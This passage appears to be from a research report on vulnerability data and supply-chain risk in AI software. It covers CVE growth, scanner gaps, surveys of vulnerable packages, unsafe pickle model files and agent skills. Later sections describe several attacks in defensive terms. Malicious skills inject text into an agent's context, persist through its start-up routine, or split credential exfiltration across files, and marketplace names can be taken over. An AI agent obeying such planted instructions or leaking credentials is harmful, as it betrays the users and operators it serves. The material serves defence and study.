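The growth that prompted the change has since accelerated. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint partly by NIST researchers, reports 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. At their 2025 pace of about 3,500 records a month, the NVD's analysts would complete roughly one record for every five published in October.

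Forecasts of new records also proved too low. In February the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, expected about 50,000 for the year, and by June it had raised this to about 66,000. The actual total had passed 67,000 by mid-September, when the forecast stood at 96,000 (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*). By 18 November the total was above 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

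Many people credit the surge to AI systems that search code for flaws. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes most of it to AI, but adds that GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck inflated the totals by cataloguing old flaws. Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records in the first ten months of 2026 that name an AI system as the finder, up from 268 in 2025. Those 2,290 records make up about 2.6% of the year's records and about 4% of the increase.

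The true share of flaws found by AI is probably a good deal higher than the credits show, because only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder. Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft. GitHub, Microsoft and Linux issued 1,424 of the 4,889 records in Syed's census, and none of those named a finder, so AI systems could have found all of those flaws without being credited.

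*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the number of vulnerabilities published by firms with and without access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to a group of large US firms, while Chinese and Russian firms could not get it. The firms with access more than doubled their published vulnerabilities relative to the Chinese and Russian firms. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and China has its own disclosure rules. It is still better evidence than the credits that AI caused part of the growth, but it can't be used to estimate AI's share of the growth across the whole database.

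### One flaw, two scanners

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in a Python package that the chatbot company uses to read PDF files. The package is on PyPI, its maintainer publishes advisories on GitHub, and the flaw isn't in any of NIST's priority groups. The days in the table are invented.

| Day | Event | Scanner that relies on the NVD's CPE names | Scanner that uses package advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
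| 0 | The maintainer releases a fix and publishes an advisory with the package name and version range | No record | No record yet |
| 2 | GitHub reviews the advisory, and OSV imports it | No record | Alert |
| 3 | GitHub publishes the CVE record, and the NVD copies it | Record without a CPE name, no alert | Alert |
| 4 | NIST marks the record "Lowest Priority" | No alert | Alert |
| 60 | Attackers use the flaw, and CISA adds it to its list | No alert | Alert |
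| 63 | NIST's analysts add the CPE name and versions | Alert | Alert |

The company with the CPE-based scanner learns of the flaw 61 days later than the other, and only because attackers have started to exploit it. Lbath and colleagues found that in every year since 2022, flaws on CISA's list were added a median of 2 to 5 days after their CVE records appeared. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were on the list on or before the day the record appeared. The NVD prioritizes exploited flaws, which therefore helps mostly after an attack has begun somewhere.

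A scanner might not depend on CPE names alone. By August, the NVD entries that Syed retrieved had an "affected" field with the issuer's own product data, next to the field for the analysts' CPE names. A scanner that reads the "affected" field could raise the alert on day 3, but it would have to handle names that each issuer chose, which is how PyTorch ended up with two vendor names.

The CPE-based scanner would be the useful one for a flaw in the model server's graphics driver or in a commercial firewall in front of the gateway, since no registry distributes them. A company has the most reason to want the NVD's analysts to resume work on products like these. NIST's priority list does at least include operating systems and network protection.

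Package databases have also received a surge of advisories. GitHub published at most 422 advisories a month in 2025 and between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). The study found signs that AI tools had helped write the fixes for 4.1% of the advisories from January to September 2026, up from 1.0% in 2025. It did not measure who found the flaws. GitHub's staff review advisories before they reach most scanners, so a delay in review would postpone the alert on day 2.

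### Flaws that nobody has published

The delays in the table are counted from when the maintainer publishes, but the finder and the maintainer have often known about the flaw for months by then. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Starlette's maintainer was criticised, but he released the fix for the May flaw 106 days after X41 D-Sec reported it, which is ordinary by this standard.

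Some reports never lead to a fix. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 reports of flaws directly to outside maintainers, who had fixed 165 (5%). Maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 reports (25%) that an outside firm reviewed before they were sent. Lbath and colleagues caution that these programmes differ in the validity and age of their reports, so an unfixed report may be wrong. But finders commonly withhold details until a fix exists or a deadline passes, and many of the remaining reports probably describe real flaws that no scanner can yet match.

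### What GitHub's files leave out

Syed compared GitHub's advisory pages with its machine-readable exports, starting from 309 reviewed advisories that publicly credit somebody for finding or reporting the flaw. GitHub had assigned the CVE numbers for 238 of them, and none of those CVE records contained the credit. The credit was also missing from all 302 files he could retrieve from GitHub's bulk export in OSV format. Both formats have a field for credits, and GitHub filled in other optional fields, such as severity, in every CVE record Syed checked.

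Users have been asking GitHub to add the credits since January 2023. The omission does not affect matching, since a scanner needs only the package name and versions. But it deprives researchers of recognition and is a large part of why nobody can say how many flaws AI systems find. Even when an issuer includes the credits, they appear only in the CVE record. Syed traced 43 such records into the NVD, and all of them lost the names because the NVD's format has no place for them.

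Six of the 309 advisories listed a CVE number for which the official CVE service had no record, so a scanner that reads only CVE data or the NVD would have missed them. The same six were absent from the bulk export, which most other databases copy. A seventh advisory, for CVE-2024-21548, was on GitHub's website and in its query service but still had no file in the export some 20 months after publication. Syed collected the data on a single day, so the six may only have been delayed, but the seventh looks like a permanent gap. The error rate is modest, at about 2% of a sample that included only advisories with credits, but an operator would have no indication that an advisory was missing.

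### A disputed record: the Ray framework

A vulnerability record can be public and correctly numbered yet not produce an alert. Ray is an open-source framework, maintained mainly by Anyscale, that spreads Python work such as model training across many machines. Users send programs to the cluster through Ray's job submission interface. The versions that researchers examined in 2023 did not authenticate users, so anyone who could reach the interface over the network could run commands on the machines.

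The security firm Bishop Fox reported Ray's lack of authentication after testing versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, and it became CVE-2023-48022 in November 2023. The CVE description lists those two versions and notes that the vendor, Anyscale, considers the report irrelevant because Ray's documentation says the software is meant only for a strictly controlled network. Anyscale fixed other flaws that researchers reported at about the same time, but regarded the lack of authentication as a design decision.

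In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been using the interface for about seven months, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. They had taken over exposed clusters, stolen credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that the dispute had kept the flaw out of many scan results, so teams that scanned thoroughly did not know they were exposed.

A scanner may not raise the alert if it or its supplier leaves out records labelled "disputed". A scanner that matched only the versions named in the description would flag 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 but miss 2.7.0, although the interface worked the same way in all three. Because there was no fix to install, an advisory also had no `fixed` version to list, and operators who set Trivy or another scanner to hide alerts without a fix would not have seen this one.

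Anyscale's position is defensible, since plenty of software is safe only behind a firewall, and an alert for every Ray installation would be false for those on a closed network. But the operators who most needed the warning had mistakenly put Ray where the documentation said not to. Comparing versions doesn't distinguish the two groups. Operators can find out which group they are in by checking from outside the network whether the cluster answers on port 8265, the default for Ray's dashboard and job interface. The check takes a minute and is worth doing whatever the scanner reports.

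### Who else maintains vulnerability data

The NVD depends on the CVE Program, which MITRE runs and the US government largely pays for. In 2025 the programme nearly lost its funding before CISA stepped in at the last minute, and some people involved in the programme began setting up an independent CVE Foundation. CISA said in September 2025 that it wanted to spread enrichment across more organisations, through Vulnrichment and other publishers authorised to add data to existing records. A year later it published a plan to improve the accuracy of CVE records and the programme's governance. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the NVD, including whether current product naming schemes are good enough, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026).

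For Python packages, the working alternatives are GitHub's database, the PyPI Advisory Database and OSV, which combines them with others. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs a European database with its own identifiers. Commercial suppliers such as VulnCheck and Snyk sell or maintain their own data. Most of these draw on CVE records to some degree, so they are not fully independent of each other.

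GCVE, the decentralised scheme with the signed directory of publishers, departs furthest from the single database. According to Dulaunoy, a GCVE record can describe a flaw, make a correction, give a statement about one product or warn that attackers are using a flaw. In the Ray case, a security firm could publish a record that exposed clusters are under attack, and Anyscale could publish its statement that the design is intentional, before the two sides settle their dispute. GCVE is also working on permanent identifiers and lists of aliases for product names, which could help with the confusion between "pytorch" and "linuxfoundation".

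With many advisory publishers, each operator has to decide which ones to trust. A national response centre can assess dozens of publishers, but a company with one security engineer will probably accept its scanner vendor's selection without seeing it. More databases also mean more duplicate identifiers to merge and more conflicting version ranges. A reasonable compromise for the chatbot company is a scanner that reads OSV for packages, the operating system supplier's advisories for the base image and the NVD for everything else.

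New European rules may help a little. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws in their products, but only those that attackers are actively exploiting. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. These reports go to ENISA and the national response teams, and the Act does not make them public when they arrive. Once a remedy exists, ENISA is to add publicly known flaws to the European database in agreement with the manufacturer. The duty falls largely on commercial suppliers, not on volunteers who maintain Python packages. It could alert authorities sooner to an attack on a commercial AI gateway, but a scanner would still have to wait for somebody to publish the advisory.

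## Surveys of vulnerable packages in AI projects

The chatbot company can look up its own packages in these databases, and several research groups have done the same for many AI projects at once to find out how exposed they are and whether they differ from other software. The most detailed survey of packages is Liu and colleagues' study of 52 language-model repositories. For the 388 imported packages that do not ship with Python, they took release histories from Libraries.io, a catalogue of open-source packages, and 890 known vulnerabilities from Snyk's database.

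### Three packages with most of the flaws

The 890 vulnerabilities include every flaw on record for these packages, whichever versions the model repositories use. A package that one repository imports counts as much as one that nearly all of them need, and 60% of the packages appear only once. TensorFlow (Google's machine-learning framework), Django (a web framework) and Ansible (a server administration tool) account for 632 of the flaws (71%). The other 49 packages with recorded flaws average about five each.

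The yearly figures therefore largely reflect one project, TensorFlow, which accounted for 200 of the 239 reports in the peak year, 2021. TensorFlow also ranked first in a separate sample of machine-learning repositories in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), with 184 occurrences in only seven repositories.

A flaw in a central package can reach many others. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) maps the dependencies among 13,486 packages related to large language models. One of the most important hubs is transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models. More than 1,300 other packages depend on it directly or indirectly. All of them could inherit a flaw in transformers, but an attacker could not necessarily exploit it in every one.

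### How long flaws stayed unpublished

Liu and colleagues measured the time from the release of each flaw's oldest affected version to the flaw's publication on Snyk. Using survival analysis, which estimates the share of flaws still unpublished after a given time, they found a median of 56.2 months, or 4.7 years. In a Python-wide study of 1,396 vulnerability reports on 698 packages, Alfadel, Costa and Shihab had found a median of 39 months. Liu and colleagues suggest that packages used for language models get less scrutiny than mature Python packages.

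TensorFlow's age may explain much of the difference. Advisory authors often enter 0 as the first affected version, as they did for the PyTorch flaw, so the flaw's age is counted from the package's first release. Google released TensorFlow in late 2015, so a flaw recorded this way and published in 2021 would seem to have been hidden for about five years, even if the mistake was much newer. A median that left out TensorFlow, Django and Ansible would show whether AI packages really get less scrutiny.

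Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the 890 flaws by the day of disclosure. They fixed another 28% later, after a median of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%. The share fixed by disclosure was higher than in the Python-wide study, where more than half of the flaws had no fix at disclosure, according to the summary in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026).

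### How many projects list a flawed version

Liu and colleagues also checked the projects' dependency files against the known flaws. They report that 25 of the 33 projects with such files (75.8%) list at least one vulnerable version. However, they count only 30 projects with dependency files when describing their sample, which would make the share 83.3%. They do not explain the discrepancy, but with either count at least three quarters of these projects list a vulnerable version.

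A project counts as vulnerable if even one entry in its dependency file allows a vulnerable version, so the percentage of vulnerable projects is sensitive to file length. Overall, 23.2% of entries allowed a vulnerable version. If each entry independently had that chance, 73% of files with five entries and 96% of files with twelve would contain at least one such entry. A long dependency file in any Python project would probably fail this test, and the researchers did not run it on ordinary projects for comparison.

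The test also counts a version range as vulnerable if it includes at least one flawed version. By this measure, 28.5% of entries that give a range were vulnerable. An entry such as "transformers 4.0 or later" would count, although a new installation would normally get the latest release. Among entries that pin an exact version, 19.8% were vulnerable. For example, the file for StarCoder, a model that writes code, pins transformers 4.28.1 and version 4.65.0 of tqdm, a progress-bar package, and both versions have known flaws.

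The repositories date from 2021 on average, so many of the pinned versions probably had no published flaws when the developers chose them. But the files mostly leave out transitive dependencies, so the test would miss flaws in those.

### How maintainers patch

To see what maintainers do about flaws, Liu and colleagues searched the 52 repositories for pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that maintainers had accepted and that contained words such as "vulnerability" and "CVE". They read the 914 results and judged that 100 fixed real vulnerabilities. Those 100 came from nine of the 52 repositories (17.3%).

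Of the 100 fixes, 79 upgraded a dependency. Half of the upgrades came within 11 days of the release of a safe version, and the slowest took 502 days.

The 11-day median covers only completed upgrades. The other 43 repositories have no recorded fix, and some may have kept a flawed version for years, so the median does not show how quickly a typical AI project patches. Even 11 days may be too slow for the flaws that attackers exploit, which typically reach CISA's list within days.

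The 17.3% may be too low. The search would miss version updates that didn't mention security, and a project that allows a range of versions may get the fixed one without any change to its dependency file. Many of these repositories also accompany a research paper and may have no active maintainer.

More popular projects had more fixes, with a reported correlation of 0.966 between GitHub stars (user bookmarks) and the number of fixes. However, the reported significance level matches a calculation over only nine repositories, so one or two very popular projects could produce most of that correlation.

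### Crashes in libraries, injection in applications

Denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or hang, is the most common type among the 890 flaws, with 262 cases. Memory errors such as reading beyond the end of a data structure come next. Only 29 flaws let an attacker run arbitrary code, but nine of those are critical. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code in a visitor's browser, ranks seventh here but was the most common type in the Python-wide study.

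Surveys of AI applications give a different picture. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects, including model servers, chat interfaces, agent frameworks and a gateway. The largest groups were:

- path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the permitted folder (121);
- injection, in which the program runs an attacker's text as code or as a command (91);
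- faulty access control (76).

Shifat and colleagues collected 295 advisories from GitHub's database that were published between January 2025 and January 2026 and mention AI terms such as "llama" or "openai". They reviewed the 133 affected packages by hand. Of these, 84 exist mainly to run or coordinate language models, and these 84 account for 226 of the advisories. Another 16 are common supporting tools such as vector databases, and 33 have little to do with language models.

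GitHub advisories can carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of programming mistakes. Code injection was the most frequent label in the 295 advisories, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization followed with 22 each. Malicious pickle files exploit unsafe deserialization. About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected the data.

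The surveys differ mainly because they cover different layers of software. TensorFlow does its calculations in native code, where a malformed input can easily cause a crash, while gateways and chat interfaces are web applications with the usual web flaws. The chatbot company runs both kinds of software, so it should expect both kinds of flaw.

### What ordinary weakness labels leave out

Shifat and colleagues found no new type of programming mistake in these advisories. That is weak evidence that none exists, because advisory writers choose the type from a fixed list and would probably file an unfamiliar mistake under the nearest label.

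The researchers also classified a random sample of 100 advisories using the ten risks that OWASP, a foundation for software security, lists for applications built on language models. Two people labelled each advisory independently and agreed well (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). An advisory could have several labels:

- supply chain, for weaknesses in models, tools or dependencies (44 advisories);
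- excessive agency, where a model has permission to do too much (20);
- prompt injection, where text supplied by an attacker changes what the model does (18).

The supply-chain label adds little, since any flaw in a package is a supply-chain risk to whoever installs it. The other two labels are more informative. One advisory describes a program that runs a model's tool arguments as a command, and an attacker's text can influence those arguments. The CWE label for command injection correctly identifies the programming mistake but does not indicate that an outsider could exploit it by writing to a chatbot.

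GitHub's advisory format has no field for this information. A scanner can match the advisory without it, but staff need it to decide which alert to handle first. A command-injection flaw that model output can reach is urgent in a public chatbot, but the same flaw may be able to wait in a tool that only administrators can start.

### How many flaws are specific to AI

Estimates of the share of AI-specific flaws range from 1.4% to 18.5%, largely because researchers define them differently. Wang and colleagues count 98 of their 529 vulnerabilities as AI-specific. The largest group, with 28 cases, is unsafe loading of model files. They also count flaws in prompt templates, which format a conversation for the model. In CVE-2024-2952, an older version of LiteLLM took such a template from a model's configuration file and processed it without adequate checks, so a malicious file could run code on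 the server. Although the file is specific to AI, web developers have long known not to pass untrusted text to a template engine.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a narrower definition. Researchers reviewed 2,888 reports submitted to huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. The reports covered 230 components. In 41 of them, a model was part of the vulnerability, and another 75 were specific to the surrounding LLM software.

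| Survey | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 529 vulnerabilities | Flaws tied to model files, prompt templates, datasets, model output or the running of models | 98 (18.5%) |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 529 | Unsafe use of model output only | 24 (4.5%) |
| *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* | 2,888 huntr reports | A model is part of the vulnerability | 41 (1.4%) |
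| Shifat and colleagues | 100 GitHub advisories | Prompt injection, alone or with other labels | 18 (18%) |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because Shifat and colleagues selected advisories that mention AI terms and sampled only from packages used with language models. Their advisories are also newer than those of Wang and colleagues, and programs that let a model run tools have become more common.

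### Problems that developers report

Developers often discuss a problem in public before anyone publishes an advisory, if anyone ever does. Nguyen, Le and Babar (*Securing the AI Supply Chain*, 2025) collected discussions from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects, then trained a small language model to recognise those about security. They found 312,868 such posts from more than 4,600 projects. Only 320 of these, about 0.1%, were linked to a CVE number.

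This does not mean that the databases miss 99.9% of flaws, because many posts can concern the same problem and the researchers count accidents that make a system unavailable as security issues. Among the 753 posts they analysed by hand, the most common subject was incompatible files, frameworks or packages (35% of posts), which often just caused a crash. The classifier also wrongly labelled some posts as security-related, and the researchers discarded 116 of the posts they drew (13.3%) for this reason.

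Dependencies came up in 24% of the posts, most often because a project used an outdated package with known flaws. Developers usually had a remedy, such as upgrading, replacing or removing the package. Problems with models and data made up about 16% of all the issues the researchers coded, but had only 33 and six coded solutions respectively, compared with 192 for dependencies.

### From research repositories to running services

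The repositories that Liu and colleagues studied contain code for building or trying out a model. A company that offers a chatbot is more likely to run a model server and a gateway. These have different dependencies, and somebody is usually responsible for updating them. The 75.8% is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI services that are vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues found 63,243 live AI services on the public internet and concluded that 45.6% had at least one vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. Three popular programs, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, made up more than 90% of the affected services. The researchers identified each service's software and version mostly from what the service disclosed, and compared this with known flaws. Like a scanner, this method can flag a service whose operator has blocked the vulnerable function. The sample also excludes services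 behind company firewalls, whose operators may be more careful or may feel less need to update.

Liu and colleagues did not test whether the vulnerable code was reachable, and they describe their results as potential exposure. Their counts are also affected by gaps in Snyk's records, and the other surveys are affected by gaps in those of GitHub, huntr or the CVE list. Bounty hunters may prefer popular programs that are easy to test, which could affect Wang and colleagues' results in particular, since 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities came from huntr. All of the package surveys used data from before the 2026 surge in CVE records, so the same packages probably have many more known flaws now.

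### Different in kind or only in degree

On this evidence, the packages in AI projects differ from other Python packages mainly in degree. Most of their flaws are familiar mistakes, and upgrading usually removes them. In both the AI sample and the Python-wide study, about half of the packages with known flaws had flaws in at least 80% of their versions. The AI packages have more versions (a median of 155, compared with 40), and their recorded flaws are concentrated in fewer packages.

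The evidence that their flaws are more severe is weaker. Liu and colleagues rate 30.2% of the flaws as high severity, compared with 25.4% in the Python-wide study. But they also rate 17.5% as low, and many of those low-severity flaws come from TensorFlow, so a single package can shift these percentages considerably.

Flaws that an attacker reaches through a model's output differ in kind from other flaws, because the attack can begin with an ordinary sentence and the model's response may vary between attempts. They make up less than 5% of the flaws in the two broader samples in the table, and a scanner can match them like any other flaw because they occur in packages with names and version numbers. Package matching does not cover model files, and developers use unsafe ones widely. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that the code of more than 5,000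 open-source repositories referred to 3,757 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe.

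## Model files and agent skills as dependencies

The model that the chatbot company downloads from Hugging Face and the skill its agent uses to look up orders may lack the stable name and version number a scanner needs.

### Names without version numbers

Hugging Face identifies each model by its owner and name and stores its files in a Git repository. Every change to the files produces a new commit hash, but many publishers never add a release number. A program that loads a model by name gets the newest files unless the developer specifies a commit, so two servers that load the same name a month apart can run different models.

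Some companies treat the commit hash as a version number. The *Supported Formats* documentation from Cloudsmith, a commercial package-hosting service, describes each Hugging Face repository as a package and each commit as a version, such as e243b1b. A commit hash identifies the files exactly, but a scanner would need the repository's history to tell which of two commits came first. With ordinary version numbers, it can tell directly that PyTorch 2.5.1 comes before 2.6.0.

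Developers also fine-tune existing models, training them further on their own examples, and publish the results under new names. The new file has a different hash, and only an optional tag on the model's page names the original. An advisory about the original model would not match the fine-tuned one, even if the problem carried over.

Skills mostly spread by copying. Developers often copy a skill's folder, including its instruction file, SKILL.md, into their own repositories. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) found about 1.6 million distinct skills in 259,596 GitHub repositories within ten months of the format's appearance, and half of all SKILL.md files were exact copies of another. Seddik used Git histories to reconstruct when each repository acquired each skill, and found that only 20.9% of copies adopted a later edit of their source. He compares this with ordinary copied code files,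 47% to 84% of which adopt security fixes from the original. This comparison overstates the difference, because most edits to a skill probably have nothing to do with security, so its users have less reason to adopt them.

Seddik's method often credits the wrong source. Where an installer had recorded a copy's origin, the method named the same repository in only 26.7% of cases. In the other cases, it usually chose a large catalogue. Seddik also measured how changes spread, which does not require finding the source. Among groups of repositories that held the same version of a skill, only 11.1% of changes reached the whole group. If the order-lookup skill's author fixed a dangerous instruction, most copies would probably still contain it.

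### What advisory formats can describe

OpenSSF lists about two dozen ecosystems whose vulnerabilities OSV covers, and none is a model hub or a skill registry, though the list may lag behind the OSV format. It does include GitHub Actions, reusable steps for building software that users also identify by owner and repository, so a repository path can work as a package name. Actions usually have version tags, but skills often don't. An advisory could give a range of commits instead, but a scanner could apply it only if the operator knew which commit a skill came from, and a copied folder doesn't include that.

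The purl scheme has a type for Hugging Face, so an inventory can identify a model and its commit in a standard way. But the purl covers the whole repository, which may contain the same model in several file formats, some safer to open than others. The skill registries do not appear to have a purl type.

CraftedSignal, a threat-information service, published a high-severity advisory in March 2026 about skills that attackers could take over. The advisory is in a machine-readable feed, but its fields for CVE numbers, vendors and products are empty, so a scanner can't match it to an inventory. Staff can still read it and check their skills by hand. Projects such as ClawSec publish separate feeds for AI agents.

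### Model files that run code

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects. One kind of instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. An ordinary PyTorch file uses these instructions to call the function that reassembles a table of weights. An attacker can instead write a file that imports a function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs with the permissions of whoever loads the file, even if the program never uses the model.

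PyTorch's `weights_only` option allows only a short list of imports needed to load weights, and loading stops with an error if the file contains any other import. The option has been the default since version 2.6.0, which also fixed a flaw in it. SafeTensors is a format from Hugging Face whose files contain no instructions. Each file has a header listing the name, number type, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers.

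These protections apply only to reading the weights. A model's repository may also contain Python files that define its structure, and Hugging Face's transformers library will run them if the developer sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The Keras framework can store code in a model file and relies on its `safe_mode` setting to block it. TensorFlow can save a model as a graph of operations, some of which may write files. No file format prevents the weights from containing a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

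Hugging Face displays the results of several outside scanners, including one from the security firm Protect AI. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories, and in January 2026 its public database listed 16,977 flagged models. That is about 1% of the repositories, though the two figures are from different dates. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to make malicious model files that scanners report as clean.

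### How far flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues used those 16,977 models in their October 2026 study. They call a model "vulnerable" if Protect AI's database flags it for code that runs when the file is opened, unsafe operations while the model runs, or a backdoor. Because they relied on the scanner's labels, the term covers both deliberate attacks and models that are probably harmless. The most referenced model in their data is a tiny model from Hugging Face that developers mostly use in automated tests.

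| Where flagged models appear | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Source code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivative models |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

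Protect AI flagged a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads because opening its pickle file could run code. The model appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which have moved to SafeTensors. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a plausible route for an attack but did not demonstrate one.

The figures for derivatives are less alarming than they look. The 24 models from that classifier account for about half of the 22,963 downloads of all 419 derivatives. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 (1.5%) have a parent that is also flagged. Many of the others may have become unsafe when somebody saved the fine-tuned version as a pickle file, although some parents may not have been scanned. However, the researchers could trace only derivatives with the optional tag filled in, so the true number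 is probably higher than 419.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how Python programs load these models, excluding test files, and found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that exposed it to the flagged problem. In 272 of these, the loading function had no safeguard against unsafe pickle files, and in 261 the developer had omitted or disabled one. Some of the 261 may be safe, because PyTorch 2.6.0 and later apply the safeguard by default when a program does not set `weights_only`. An ordinary package scanner could settle that by checking the PyTorch version.

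The researchers found no recurring pattern in which developers checked a model's hash or publisher, but their method could have missed such checks. They kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each framework, which would exclude a rare check. They also discarded most text values in the code other than the model's name, so the data would probably not include a commit hash that a developer had specified when loading the model.

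### Who owns a skill's name

Skill marketplaces distribute skills in two ways. ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, hosts the files itself. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly point to repositories on GitHub, so whoever controls the GitHub account controls the skill. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 skills from these three marketplaces and GitHub, and found that some of the pointers were open to takeover:

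1. A developer renames a GitHub account, and GitHub redirects the old address to the new one.
2. The old username becomes available, and an attacker registers it.
3. The attacker creates a repository with the same name as the old one, which ends the redirect.
4. The marketplace still lists the old address, so anyone who installs the skill gets the attacker's files.

GitHub blocks the reuse of a repository's name after a rename, but only if the repository had enough downloads. To find unprotected names, Holzbauer and colleagues registered the old usernames and checked whether GitHub would accept the repository names, without creating the repositories. Seven repository names were available, and marketplace entries for 121 skills pointed to them. The most popular skill had 2,032 downloads, and the median had 25. The researchers kept the usernames so nobody else could use them. They had to register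 accounts by hand and checked only repositories with at least five stars, so there are probably more available names.

A marketplace that hosts the files avoids this attack, but it can allow a similar one if it lets others reuse deleted names. Some registries free a name after a fixed period, such as 90 days. If a skill's lockfile records only the name and version, an attacker who claims the name can publish different files under the same version number, and the installer will accept them.

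The installer may also use several sources, such as a company's own collection and a public marketplace. If both have a skill called "order-lookup", the one installed depends on the installer's rules, which may favour the highest version number. An attacker could then publish version 99 on the public marketplace, and the installer would choose it over the company's own skill.

### Updates that ask for more

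A skill usually has the same permissions as the agent that uses it, so if a user has allowed the agent to run commands, edit files and use the network, every installed skill can do the same. Some formats also let a skill list tools that the agent may use without asking the user while the skill is active.

Updates can extend this access. Suppose version 1.0.0 of the order-lookup skill needs no passwords or keys, and version 1.0.1 lists the company's cloud access key among its requirements. Many installers would apply the update automatically and supply the key, because they treat the user's original approval as covering any later version with the same name. Staff would have to compare the two versions to notice the change. If an installer follows the newest commit of a repository, there may be no version number to show that the skill has changed.

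A skill can also affect an agent even when the skill isn't in use. Agents commonly read the descriptions of all installed skills at every request to decide which one fits the task, so a skill's author can put text in front of the model each time. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill called project-init that added a command to the agent's start-up routine, so after one use, every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code. Deleting the skill's folder might not remove that command.

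Skills can also install packages from PyPI, npm and other registries. A scanner can match these to advisories like any other package, but only if staff take the inventory on a machine where the skill has already installed them.

### How many skills are malicious

Published rates of unsafe agent skills range from less than 0.2% to more than 40%, mainly because some count alerts and others count confirmed attacks. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with 98,380 skills from two registries. The study used pattern matching and a language model to select 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran them in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, all of which the registries removed.

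*MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts. An attack can be split into steps that each look harmless alone: one file tells the agent to collect diagnostic information, another lists a credentials file as part of it, and a third uploads the result. The detector flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries. The researchers judged 400 of those malicious, though the registries had not yet confirmed this.

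| Source | Skills | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 14,244 | An alert | 41.93% |
| Socket's scanner on Skills.sh, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 56,695 | An alert | 3.79% |
| An earlier survey that Holzbauer and colleagues cite | 31,132 | A security weakness, whether deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (*MalSkills*) | 150,108 | Malicious on manual review | 0.27% |
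| Liu and colleagues (*Do Not Mention This to the User*) | 98,380 | Malicious when run and on manual review | 0.16% |

The last two figures are the best evidence for broad collections of skills in early 2026, and both are minimums. Neither group reviewed the skills that its first filter cleared, and a skill that waits for a particular date or input could easily do nothing during a 60-second container run.

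Scanner alerts don't reliably confirm that a skill is malicious, because scanners rarely agree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one and just 33 by all five. CraftedSignal advises waiting for two scanners to agree before treating a skill as malicious. In this sample, that rule would have excluded 72% of the flagged skills, possibly including some real attacks.

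Holzbauer and colleagues then used a language model to compare flagged skills with the rest of their repositories. For example, a skill that runs network scans looks less suspicious in a project about network testing. Of the 2,887 flagged cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The sample excluded ClawHub skills, which have no GitHub repository to compare. Two reviewers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and found all 18 benign. With so few suspicious cases to find, this check shows little about how many attacks the method would miss. An attacker could also write a repository that matches the skill.

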